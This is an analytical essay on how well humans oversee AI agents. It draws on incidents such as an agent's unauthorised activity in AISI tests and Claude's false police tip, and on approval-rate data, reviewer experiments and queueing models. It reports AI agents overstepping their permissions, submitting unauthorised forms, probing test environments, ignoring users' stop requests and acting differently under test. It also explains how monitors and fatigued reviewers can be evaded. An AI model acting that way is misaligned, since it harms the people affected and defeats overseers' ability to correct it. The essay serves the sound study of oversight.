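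The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, but AISI staff learned of it only on the morning of 28 July, when the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff started reading the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious proposal. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines involved.

Nearly all of the delay therefore came before anyone noticed. Cutting the hour to a minute would have made little difference to an event that had lasted up to three days. Earlier detection could have helped more, partly because one agent had left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

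The live monitoring alert led staff directly to one of the 10 affected runs. They found the full extent of the problem only when they reviewed all 122 runs, using software to scan the logs and experts to read them. One in 10 is not a fair estimate of the monitoring's hit rate, because most of the 19 actions belonged to one connected episode and the monitoring was not designed to follow the tests. AISI accepts that purpose-built monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner, and is now introducing it.

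The maintainer's success is similarly hard to generalise from. It shows that a person can catch a harmful contribution from an agent even under pressure to approve it, but not how often other maintainers would. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but judged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". It is also checking earlier tests for similar behaviour that nobody noticed at the time.

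### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July, ten days before AISI's alert, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on an assignment to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. One of the pages belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the form to say it might know something about a real case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

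The police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*), 81 days after Claude sent it. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam; nobody had forwarded it to them.

The spam label kept detectives from wasting time on a false lead, whether a person or a filter applied it. But it was poor oversight. Whoever sorts spam on a tip site sees only the message, not the agent's log, and would have no reason to contact Anthropic about one more worthless submission. Discarding the tip quietly also removed a chance for Anthropic to learn of the problem through a police complaint. The maintainer at least challenged the agent in public, where others could see it.

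Only Anthropic could have stopped Claude before it submitted the form. Afterward, Anthropic and the police could only limit the consequences. Requiring human approval before forms were submitted would have given someone a chance to stop this one, although a reviewer approving hundreds of harmless test forms might well have let it through.

The tip was not the only case. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the behaviour the company found into four kinds, one of which is submitting a sensitive form on a real website when Claude should not have. The company describes the impact of these cases as minimal and says it notified each government agency involved. Fortune reports another case in which a model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before that step. Telling an agent to stop before submitting is much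 weaker than making it wait for approval, because an agent that has only been told to stop can still submit the form without anyone's permission.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by removing live web access from its internal evaluations. Anthropic had already introduced a more selective measure in August, an automatic checker described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The checker looks for models aggressively probing or trying to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, who therefore doesn't have to react faster than the agent. But the checker can stop only the behaviour it looks for. Claude was on the Philadelphia site because its assignment had sent it to real web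 pages, so filling in a form there would not obviously have counted as an escape.

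## What people catch when they review AI agents' work

The maintainer who refused the malicious code showed that a person at an approval gate can stop an agent. Researchers have started measuring how often people manage this by planting faults in agents' work and counting how many reviewers find them. Companies that make agents have also published figures on how their customers use approval gates.

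### How often people say yes

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of the agent's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company's earlier figure was 93 per cent. Users may be paying less attention, newer models may propose fewer commands worth refusing, or the two figures may count requests differently.

The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude shows them before it starts work, a much higher rate than for permission requests, so they evidently read some of what they are asked to approve. Plans come up less often than permission requests and concern choices that developers have opinions about. But a developer may reject a plan only because they prefer a different design, so the 39 per cent does not measure how much danger people catch.

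Approval rates also leave out the requests that users have switched off. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without approval. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission requests turned off.

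Experienced users let agents act without asking permission more often than new users do. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports from an Anthropic study that new users approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with some 750 sessions behind them do so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, but the increase is small, from about 5 per cent of turns to 9. These figures compare different groups of people. Those who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it, and they may have trusted it more from the start.

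### One dangerous command

Anthropic then measured how often people let dangerous commands through. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

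Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused. Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, so most of them were recognisable as dangerous.

If everyone who read the request properly would have refused it, only about one tester in seven read it properly. But some may have read it and approved it because the test environment held nothing they cared about, and the experiment can't show how many did. Calculating the testers' sensitivity (d′) also requires a false alarm rate. If they refused harmless requests about 3 per cent of the time, as ordinary users do, their d′ was about 0.8, compared with 2.9 for Reviewer A in the earlier example. That calculation assumes they considered every request, which is doubtful.

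Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Approval fatigue probably explains part of the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Unless the command appeared at a random point in the session, the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

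Testers missed 83 per cent while still fresh, a much bigger problem than the later 12-point fall in their detection rate. As in the vigilance experiments, shorter sessions would help but would not prevent the misses that fresh people make.

Developers working on their own code should be more careful than paid testers because they have more to lose. But they answer requests for months, and dangerous requests are surely much rarer than one a session. It is hard to say which difference matters more. Anthropic published the result to support replacing manual approval with its own checker, so it had an interest in a low figure, and an independent replication would be useful.

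The company also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those in which users approved actions manually, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. This confirms that people approve harmful actions outside experiments, but the figure can't be used to calculate what share they catch, because it excludes the harmful actions that users refused.

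### Confident reviewers and silent defects

People might do better if they had several minutes to examine a finished piece of work. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 people who could program in Python. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and had an obvious defect in two others, which made an automatic check fail. In the other two, the code had a silent defect: it passed the check but broke a written requirement. The instructions included a warning that the check covered only basic functions.

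Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

Hardly any of the misses came from doing nothing. The researchers traced what participants did in each of the 71 cases:

| Stage reached | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required check | 65 | 92% |
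| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 | 56% |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 49% |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 42% |
| Fixed it | 26 | 37% |

Participants fixed the other two defects by reading and editing the code directly.

The largest loss is between the first two rows. In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work would not necessarily reveal this. A test with a cancelled charge was sensible but missed the defect. To find it, a participant had to try something like a charge followed by an equal refund and notice that the balance was not zero. In 23 of the 71 cases, participants used only generic checks that would suit any program.

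Five more reviewers produced the evidence they needed but did not realize what it meant. Anyone watching them run tests would have thought they were reviewing carefully.

Participants' confidence did not reveal who had found a defect, averaging 4.3 out of 5 in the first round for defects they fixed and 4.1 for those they missed. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were slightly more informative, but only when the researchers compared ratings from the same person. The 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking almost a point higher on the one they fixed.

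Participants also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 where they did not. Some of the extra time must have gone on fixing the defect, so the difference does not show that five more minutes would have helped participants find the defects they missed. Those who found the defect spent 62 per cent of their time not typing, against 43 per cent for those who did not, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A manager who judged reviewers by how much they typed could easily reward the less effective ones.

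Halfway through, participants learned how well their first three solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28 to 51 per cent, while their confidence barely changed. They checked no more often than before, but chose better things to check and understood the results better. Because everyone received the feedback, its effect cannot be separated from that of practice.

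An obvious defect may also make people more alert for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious one, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and overall the participants did no better after meeting an obvious defect than before, so I would not build a review process on this.

The 39 per cent figure is specific to these defects. Participants fixed 75 per cent of the billing defects but 8 per cent of those in the hardest task. Two-thirds of the tasks contained a fault, far more than most developers would tolerate from an agent, and the research on rare targets suggests that people would search less thoroughly if faults were scarce. On the other hand, professional reviewers who know their own code might do better. Most participants rated themselves as intermediate programmers, and one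 reported making less effort because the tasks felt low stakes.

Passi and Singh observed people with more of these advantages. In the biology laboratory where an agent measured a single fruit fly, biologists and computer scientists wrote the tasks themselves, knew how a competent scientist would do them, and went through the logs after each run. They still came across results that looked right but came from a shortcut, misaligned data or a flawed reference answer. A flawed reference answer is especially awkward because reviewers check results against it.

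Passi and Singh argue that a person needs four things to oversee an agent: knowledge of what it can and cannot do, sight of what it is doing, control over it, and the chance to step in before harm is done. Dissanayake's participants could see all the code and change it before handing it over, but many did not know where it was likely to be wrong. The fieldwork shows how such failures happen but not how often. The researchers in the laboratory were also looking for ways agents fail, so they would have found more failures than researchers interested only in their results.

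### What a steady revert rate can hide

Experiments are small and artificial, but there is also evidence from code in real companies. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, but the share later reverted, or undone, did not rise.

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report a similar result among Anthropic's own staff in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, which compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the work, the adopters added much more code, and engineers deleted or reverted agents' code no more often than code that people had written. Engineers chose when to adopt agents, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

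These results are reassuring about one thing. If agents had been filling the code with changes that visibly broke it, reverts should have gone up. They are much less informative about review. Let b be the share of changes with a serious fault, h the share of those faults that reviewers catch, and v the chance that somebody later discovers a fault that got through and reverts the change. The revert rate is then

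R = b(1 − h)v.

A steady R is compatible with a collapse in h, as these invented figures show:

| | Changes with a fault (b) | Faults caught in review (h) | Faulty changes accepted | Discovery and revert (v) | Revert rate (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 10% | 60% | 4% | 50% | 2% |
| After agents | 5% | 20% | 4% | 50% | 2% |

In this case, agents write better code than people did, reviewers catch a third as many faults as they used to, and the revert rate stays the same. The rate would also stay the same if more faults got through but developers had less time to discover them. The main worry is silent defects, such as a billing program leaving out refunds, because nobody reverts the code until someone notices the problem.

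The number of faulty changes can also grow while the rate stays steady. If a firm goes from accepting 1,000 changes a month to 2,000 and still 4 per cent of them are faulty, it accepts 80 faulty changes a month instead of 40.

### A simulated reviewer who tires

If people approve more carelessly as requests pile up, sending them more requests might make a system less safe. Turan (2026) simulated this in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. A guard program gives each action an agent proposes a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions above a threshold go to a reviewer, and the rest go ahead. A dangerous action can get through because the guard lets it pass or because the reviewer, having seen too many requests, approves it.

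Turan assumed that the chance of the reviewer catching a dangerous action, r, depends on how many reviews they have done so far, ℓ, and on their capacity, C:

r(ℓ) = max[0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)].

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 reviews, 90 per cent at the 30th, half at the 50th, and a fifth from the 65th onwards.

Turan tested this on 125 actions, 83 of which counted as dangerous, and varied the threshold to find the safest setting. The table shows how many dangerous actions got through at that setting and when the guard escalated every action.

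| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, escalating 64 per cent of actions produces 80 reviews. Escalating everything adds another 45, all done at the reviewer's lowest level of reliability, and the reviewer reaches some dangerous actions later, when more tired.

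This is a simulation with no human reviewers. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data, and acknowledges that the result follows directly from that assumption. The 125 actions were deliberately difficult, which made the guard weak and the misses high. The order of the actions also affects the result. With every action escalated, the formula would let through just over half of the dangerous ones if they were spread evenly, so the 57 per cent implies that they tended to come late.

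Even the count of 83 is disputable, because it comes from one person's labels. When Turan had an AI model label the same actions in the role of three reviewers, the cautious one called 45 of them safe and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. Real teams presumably disagree too, so some apparent misses may be differences of opinion about risk.

Two of Turan's assumptions conflict with evidence from people. The first is that a reviewer never recovers, but Mackworth's watchers did after a break. The second is that the reviewer starts out perfect, but Anthropic's testers refused only 17 per cent of dangerous commands when fresh.

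Turan's conclusion could still hold with those lower rates. Suppose a guard wrongly lets through a tenth of dangerous actions but cuts the number of requests enough to keep the reviewer from tiring. The reviewer then stops 17 per cent of the remaining nine-tenths, or about 15 per cent of all dangerous actions. A reviewer who sees every request, and sees most of the dangerous ones after the first 50, stops about 5 per cent. If fatigue caused the drop, adding the guard triples the share of dangerous actions stopped, but about 85 per cent still get through.

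### Two minutes for an hour of work

People already seem to spread their attention thinly across their agents' work. By August 2026, the agents that Anthropic employees ran interactively were working six hours for every hour the employees worked, according to the company's staff report by Wilmers and colleagues. In its research organisation, the ratio was 19 to one. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

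Employees have responded with what the report calls meta-work, which includes monitoring agents and building tools that make their activity easier to see. Its share rose from 10 to 22 per cent, according to the Korean summary. If that is a share of working time, employees spend 0.22 hours on meta-work for every six hours of agent work, or about two minutes per agent-hour. They must spend less than that reading what agents did, since some of the time goes to building tools. Good tools could let employees check more in two minutes than they could otherwise.

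Agents also spend a lot of time waiting for people. According to the Korean summary, they wait for about 80 per cent of the time in interactive sessions. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, says instead that waiting for people accounts for 80 per cent of session delays, which is a much weaker claim. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, supports the stronger claim, writing that the agents wait for longer than they work. He also points out that the report never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

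The waiting does not reduce safety, but anyone who sees a row of idle agents will be tempted to remove whatever is holding them up. This may be one reason a quarter of Claude Code sessions start with permission requests turned off. Some of the waiting must be for new instructions, though, and turning off the requests would not shorten that.

Hours of supervision are a poor measure of the share of problems that reviewers catch. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company tell the public, among other things, how well people oversee its agents' actions. Seeded tests would be the most direct way to measure this.

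### Whether using agents makes people worse at checking them

All of this evidence concerns today's reviewers, and Mitchell and colleagues expect reviewers to get worse, because people who leave the work to agents practice it less and lose track of what is going on. The checks left to them are also the difficult ones. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation in 1983, when writing about industrial operators.

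Mitchell and colleagues add that poor review could make later agents worse. Companies commonly train models on people's reactions to their output, so if tired or unskilled reviewers approve bad work, later models may learn that the work was good.

They cite evidence that developers who supervised agents became "cognitively distant from the code they must review", and that experienced developers relied on agents too much when working in an unfamiliar language. They also cite less direct evidence, such as a finding of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with AI. One of the 12 people whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said that their own coding skills were "getting rusty", and some engineers in a 2025 Anthropic survey worried about losing the skills they need to write and criticise code.

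Much of this evidence shows people making less effort while they have help, not losing an ability. A developer who skims an agent's code may still be able to read it carefully. To show a lasting loss, researchers would have to test the same people over months, ideally comparing them with others who did not use agents.

The 36-person experiment partly supports the argument. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. Only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part, and participants rated their own skill, but the trend fits the claim that checking depends on skill. Experience with agents made no detectable difference. If heavy use quickly reduced the ability to check, heavy users should have done worse. However, they may have been better programmers to begin with, which would hide a loss, and 36 people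 are too few to rule out a modest one.

The improvement between the two rounds gives some reason for optimism. Within a single session, participants went from fixing about a quarter of the silent defects to fixing half. Among other things, they had lacked the habit of asking what could be wrong with this particular program, which people can practise without writing the program themselves. Agents can also teach people how code works. Anthropic's engineers said they used Claude most often to fix errors and to learn how existing code worked.

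The work could get safer on average even if reviewers got worse. If agents make half as many serious mistakes and reviewers catch 20 per cent of them instead of 40, the number that gets through falls by a third. But Passi and Singh argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent, and the mistakes that remain may be the hardest to spot.

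The argument seems stronger for people who haven't yet learned the work than for those who have. Today's experienced reviewers learned to program before agents could do it for them. According to the Korean summary, junior staff fell from 27 to 9 per cent of new technical hires at Anthropic. If other companies do the same, fewer people will spend their early years writing code and learning how it fails, and companies may struggle to replace their current reviewers.

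## Estimating how much oversight a review team provides

The evidence so far covers separate parts of oversight, but a company that deploys agents needs a single figure, the share of harmful actions that its reviewers stop. It can estimate that share by multiplying the chances of success at each stage.

### The chain of probabilities

Let L be the chance that a reviewer looks at a harmful action, N the chance that they notice the problem if they look, R the chance that they report it if they notice, and T the chance that somebody stops it in time if they report it. Then

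share of harmful actions stopped = L × N × R × T.

Suppose ten reviewers each spend six hours a day checking agents' actions and take two minutes per action. Together they check 1,800 actions a day. If the agents perform 50,000 actions a day and the reviewers choose which to check at random, the reviewers check 3.6 per cent. Suppose also that they notice 60 per cent of the harmful actions they check, that they report 75 per cent of those they notice, and that half the reports lead somebody to stop the action in time.

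The second column adds the detector from the earlier example, which catches 80 per cent of harmful actions and raises 1,504 alerts a day. The reviewers have time to open them all.

| | Random checks | Checks on alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the harmful action (L) | 3.6% | 80% |
| Notice the problem (N) | 60% | 60% |
| Report it (R) | 75% | 75% |
| Stop it in time (T) | 50% | 50% |
| All four | 0.8% | 18% |

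If five actions a day are harmful, the team stops about one of them every 25 days with random checks and nearly one a day with the detector.

The estimate of 18 per cent depends on reviewers noticing 60 per cent of problems even though only four of the 1,504 alerts are real. People miss more when targets are rare, so a test with many faults will give too high a figure for N. If N is 40 per cent, the team stops 12 per cent instead of 18. The effect should be at least as strong in random checks, where only one action in 10,000 is harmful, so it is no reason to prefer them.

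### Coverage at a company that builds frontier models

The invented team makes 9,000 checks in a five-day week, which is a lot by the standards of companies that build the most advanced models. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects what these companies have published about their own internal agents. Anthropic's monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them, although a transcript can contain many actions and takes longer to read.

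The flags cover one or two transcripts in every thousand, so people read at most about one transcript in a million. Pistillo and colleagues infer that 0.001 to 0.01 per cent of OpenAI's internal coding runs went to further review.

These figures measure coverage, which equals L, the share of harmful activity that people look at, only when people choose what to review at random. If Anthropic's staff picked 50 flags at random, L could not exceed 0.05 per cent however good the monitors were. But software filters and summarises the flags first. If it reliably puts the worst cases at the top, and there are fewer than 50 of them, L could be high even though people read almost nothing. The software could also discard subtle cases, which nobody would then see, and the published numbers don't show which of these happens.

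The chain also leaves out harm that software blocks without involving a person. It estimates what human reviewers add, so a low result does not mean that a company's agents are out of control.

### When multiplying gives the wrong answer

The formula is exact only if each figure is calculated from the events that got through the previous stage. Using averages over all harmful actions instead can make the estimate wrong.

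Suppose half of the agents' harmful actions are fast and obvious, such as deleting a database, and half are slow and subtle, such as copying out customer records a few at a time. Reviewers notice 90 per cent of the fast ones and 30 per cent of the slow ones, but there is time to stop only the slow ones. Multiplying the average share noticed (60 per cent) by the share slow enough to stop (50 per cent) gives an estimate that reviewers can stop 30 per cent of harmful actions. They can actually stop only 15 per cent, because the actions they notice most easily are the ones that happen too fast to stop.

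A team makes a similar error if it adds a second reviewer and assumes that the two miss problems independently. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out that the benefit of a second check depends on how often it misses the problems that the first one missed. Two reviewers who read the same summary will tend to overlook the same things. If each reviewer misses 40 per cent of problems independently, the pair misses 16 per cent. If the second instead misses 70 per cent of what the first missed, the pair misses 28 per cent.

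### Which figure matters most

Doubling any one of the four chances doubles the result, but some have more room to improve than others, and some are more uncertain. The table starts from the 18 per cent case and changes one figure at a time.

| Figure changed | Low value | Share stopped | High value | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look (80%) | 3.6% | 0.8% | 95% | 21% |
| Notice (60%) | 14% | 4% | 88% | 26% |
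| Report (75%) | 25% | 6% | 100% | 24% |
| Stop in time (50%) | 10% | 4% | 100% | 36% |

Some of these values come from earlier evidence, and the others are invented. Anthropic's testers refused 14 per cent of dangerous commands, and radiologists found 88 per cent of cancers when half the cases had cancer. Camera operators reported a quarter of crime-related incidents to the police. An approval gate brings reporting and stopping close to 100 per cent.

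Without a detector, oversight is limited mainly by how little the team looks at. A team that checked at random and was perfect at the other three stages would still stop only 3.6 per cent. With a detector, stopping in time has the most room to improve. If the agent also waited for an answer to every alert, the team would stop 48 per cent, and nearly all the remaining loss would come from what the detector and the reviewers failed to recognise.

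The team stops about one in 8,000 harmful actions with all four low values and 84 per cent with all four high values. This range is so wide that the 18 per cent estimate is useless as a forecast, but it can help a team decide what to measure first. The first candidate is how often reviewers notice harmful actions, because the evidence about people reviewing agents conflicts most on that point.

### Longer checks or more of them

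The four figures also affect one another. A reviewer who spends longer on each check should notice more but has time for fewer checks. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model this by assuming that the chance of missing an error after reviewing for r hours is

p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞)e^(−κr).

Here p₀ is the chance of missing an error without any review, p∞ is the share of errors that no amount of review would reveal, and κ is the reviewer's skill. Each extra minute of review therefore helps less than the one before.

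Suppose a fifth of harmful actions look innocent however long anyone studies them, and each minute of checking halves the number of the rest that are still unnoticed. Reviewers who spend two minutes on each check would then notice 60 per cent of the harmful actions they check, as assumed above. The last two columns show the share of all harmful actions that the ten reviewers would notice.

| Time per check | Checks a day | Chance of noticing | Random checks | Checks on alerts |
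|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3,600 | 40% | 2.9% | 32% |
| 2 minutes | 1,800 | 60% | 2.2% | 48% |
| 3 minutes | 1,200 | 70% | 1.7% | 45% |
| 4 minutes | 900 | 75% | 1.4% | 36% |

When reviewers check actions at random, quick glances work best because there is always another unread action. When they respond to alerts, the best time is about 2.4 minutes per alert, which is the longest they can take and still open every one. At one minute per alert, the team is idle for most of the day, and at four minutes, it leaves 600 alerts unopened.

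There is little evidence for the exact curve. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested AI reviewers, all running Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 25 defective drafts at each of several lookup budgets. The reviewers caught none of the defects with no lookups, 32 per cent with one, 48 per cent with three and all of them with nine. The first lookup helped far more than the others because the reviewers chose it well, picking the defective line twice as often as a random choice would. After that, returns were level, at eight or nine percentage points per lookup. People may behave differently. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants often ran checks that could not have exposed the defect, and spending more time on those checks would not have helped.

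### Why a busy team answers late

Checks of 2.4 minutes would keep all ten reviewers busy all day and make alerts wait. Alerts arrive irregularly, so a backlog sometimes builds up, and reviewers can clear it only in the time they have to spare. A team with 10 per cent of its time to spare clears a given backlog ten times as fast as a team with 1 per cent.

For one reviewer and alerts that arrive at random, Bartolucci and Vivo give the average wait before a check begins as

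wait = [ρ / (1 − ρ)] × [(1 + c²) / 2] × s.

The load, ρ, is the share of the reviewer's time spent on checks, and s is the average length of a check. The term c² measures how much checks vary in length, and is the variance of their lengths divided by the square of the average length. A common assumption is that check lengths follow an exponential distribution, with many short checks and a few long ones. In that case c² equals 1 and the middle term drops out. If checks average two minutes, the average wait under this assumption is two minutes when the reviewer is busy half the time, 18 minutes at 90 per cent and over three hours at 99 per cent.

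Alerts wait much less when ten reviewers share one queue, because an alert waits only if all ten are busy. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for controlling agents, uses the standard formula for this case. The average wait is the chance that all ten are busy divided by the team's spare capacity, which is the number of alerts it can handle per minute minus the number that arrive per minute. The table applies this formula to the invented team, assuming each check takes two minutes.

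| Alerts a day | Load | Average wait | Alerts that wait over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 50% | 1 second | almost none |
| 1,350 | 75% | 15 seconds | almost none |
| 1,504 | 84% | 36 seconds | 0.01% |
| 1,620 | 90% | 1.3 minutes | 0.5% |
| 1,710 | 95% | 3.3 minutes | 7% |
| 1,782 | 99% | 19 minutes | 58% |

At its present load, the team starts on an alert after about half a minute. If alerts rise by 18 per cent, to 1,782, the wait rises more than thirtyfold, to about 19 minutes. Agents could easily cause such an increase, given that the number of pull requests they started on GitHub grew sixfold in six months. At 1,800 alerts or more, the backlog grows without limit. The figures for the highest loads are long-run averages and assume that reviewers carry any backlog over to the next day. A single six-hour shift that started with an empty queue would usually end before the wait reached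 19 minutes.

Whether a wait matters depends on how long somebody has to undo the action before the damage grows. *SARC* calls this the reversibility window. In its example, an agent that wants to place a purchase order of €50,000 or more must wait up to 600 seconds for a manager. Almost every order would reach a manager within that window at 84 per cent load, but more than half would not at 99 per cent. If an agent has already started deleting files, review would be too slow even at the lightest load in the table, because the check itself takes two minutes.

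The wait is longer in real work than the table suggests, for three reasons. First, checks vary in length. If 95 per cent of checks take one minute and the rest take 21, the average is still two minutes, but with a single reviewer the wait nearly triples. Second, agents may run all night. If the ten reviewers all work the same six hours, three-quarters of alerts will arrive when nobody is there. Third, people do not work at full load all day. The draft camera-room standard, *Human factors requirements in the design of CCTV systems*, recommends a load of 75 per cent and accepts 100 per cent only for limited periods such as emergencies. At 75 per cent, the team could open 1,350 alerts a day and would need 12 people to open all 1,504.

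A growing queue may also change how people review. Bartolucci and Vivo show that when other tasks are waiting, a reviewer who wants to minimise total loss should let more low-risk and medium-risk work through unread and spend less time on the rest. This is a mathematical result, not an observation of real reviewers, but it means that N can fall as the queue grows even if nobody is tired or careless. Any errors they let through may return later as extra work, which lengthens the queue. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models a review centre in which each additional waiting task adds at least as much loss as the one before, so passing a task to a person may be worthwhile on a quiet day but not on a busy one.

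A team must therefore decide what happens when nobody answers in time. *SARC* requires the system to refuse the action. If the system allows it instead, flagged actions will go ahead without human approval when the team is busiest. Refusing prevents this, but it also blocks the agents' useful work. At 99 per cent load, more than half of the flagged actions would fail, and almost all of those would be harmless.

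A fast answer also helps only if the agent obeys it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies incidents in which AI systems failed their users, including some where people recognised the problem but could not regain control. In 25 of 42 such failures among less autonomous systems, the system carried on or got worse after the user objected. Users of Replika, a companion chatbot, reported that it kept making sexual advances after they told it to stop. They could only ask it to behave differently. A stop command that the surrounding software enforces does not depend on the agent's cooperation, so a team that relies on instructions alone should assume a lower T.

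### What carries over from the camera room

The comparison between CCTV operators and people who review AI agents is stronger at some stages of the chain than at others.

At the looking stage, CCTV operators and agent reviewers both have more activity to check than they have time for. But an agent's log is text, and software can search a whole day's actions for a particular command in seconds. A team with a good detector can therefore have a high L, and camera-to-operator ratios are a poor guide to its oversight. The ratios are more useful for a team that samples by hand or watches agents live. Unreliable alerts limit both CCTV monitoring and agent review, because a detector that produces more alerts than reviewers can open leaves some harmful actions unopened.

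At the noticing stage, the vigilance decrement matters less for reviewers than for camera operators, because reviewers can pause, reread a log or replay the run. Rare targets are a problem in both jobs.

Logs often contain evidence that a reviewer could use to catch an error before a run fails. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72 per cent of them, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88 per cent of those cases no agent acted on it. The errors typically entered about a fifth of the way through, long before the failure was visible, so a person reading along would often have had both the evidence and time to act on it. However, Claude annotated the logs, and it had the information that every run had failed. A reviewer who reads mostly successful runs would not have that information.

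An agent could also tire the reviewer on purpose to make its harmful actions harder to notice, which people watched on street CCTV rarely do. In Turan's simulation, a harmful action hidden among 50 routine ones got past a heavily loaded reviewer 40 per cent of the time.

Evidence from CCTV control rooms is most useful at the reporting stage. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists what people need to intervene, including authority, expertise, a correct understanding of the situation, willingness to act, and coordination when several people share the job. Camera operators usually lacked authority, and slow police responses made them less willing to act. Their low reporting rates are therefore a reasonable guide to how reviewers will behave when they must persuade a security team to act, but not to how developers will behave at an approval gate.

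The two jobs can differ most in stopping problems in time, because software can pause an agent. Some camera work has a comparable pause. The draft standard describes a remote operator who has five seconds, after the barriers close and before a bridge starts to open, to check the deck and press an emergency stop if anyone is on it. The designers chose that interval, whereas a street operator depends on how far away the nearest police car is. A team that lets its agents run and reacts to alerts has no built-in pause either, so slow responses will lower its T as they do the street operator's.

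Undoing an agent's work afterwards is often not enough to correct an error. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of 95 cases. In most of the others, the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. Restoring an agent also cannot recall a message it has sent.

The strongest objection to the comparison is that the chain leaves out deterrence. The 15 per cent reduction in crime where staff monitored cameras may include offences that people were deterred from attempting, while the chain covers only harmful actions that an agent attempts. Agents may not be deterred as people are. In *A Criminology of Machines*, Campedelli (2025) treats it as an open question whether theories of crime developed for people will be enough to explain harmful behaviour that arises when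 AI agents interact.

Pistillo and colleagues note that AI models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test. This resembles deterrence but may not make anyone safer. A driver who slows down for all speed cameras, real or fake, drives more safely near them, but a model that can tell tests from real work could behave well only in the tests.

### Replacing assumptions with measurements

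A team can replace its assumed figures with measured ones by planting known problems and tracking what happens to them. Airports have done this for years with threat image projection, in which software inserts an image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener flags a suspicious item, the system immediately shows whether it planted one. If it did, the screener inspects the X-ray again without the fake image. If not, staff search the bag. The software records each planted item as a hit or a miss.

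*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system aimed to plant an image in 2.9 per cent of bags. The paper compared the screeners' results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more of the planted images also found more of the real items.

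The button tests only noticing. A review team can measure the other stages by letting some planted problems run further:

| Figure | What the team plants | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Look | Harmful actions in the full stream | How many reach a reviewer |
| Notice | Harmful actions among the alerts | How many the reviewer marks as a problem |
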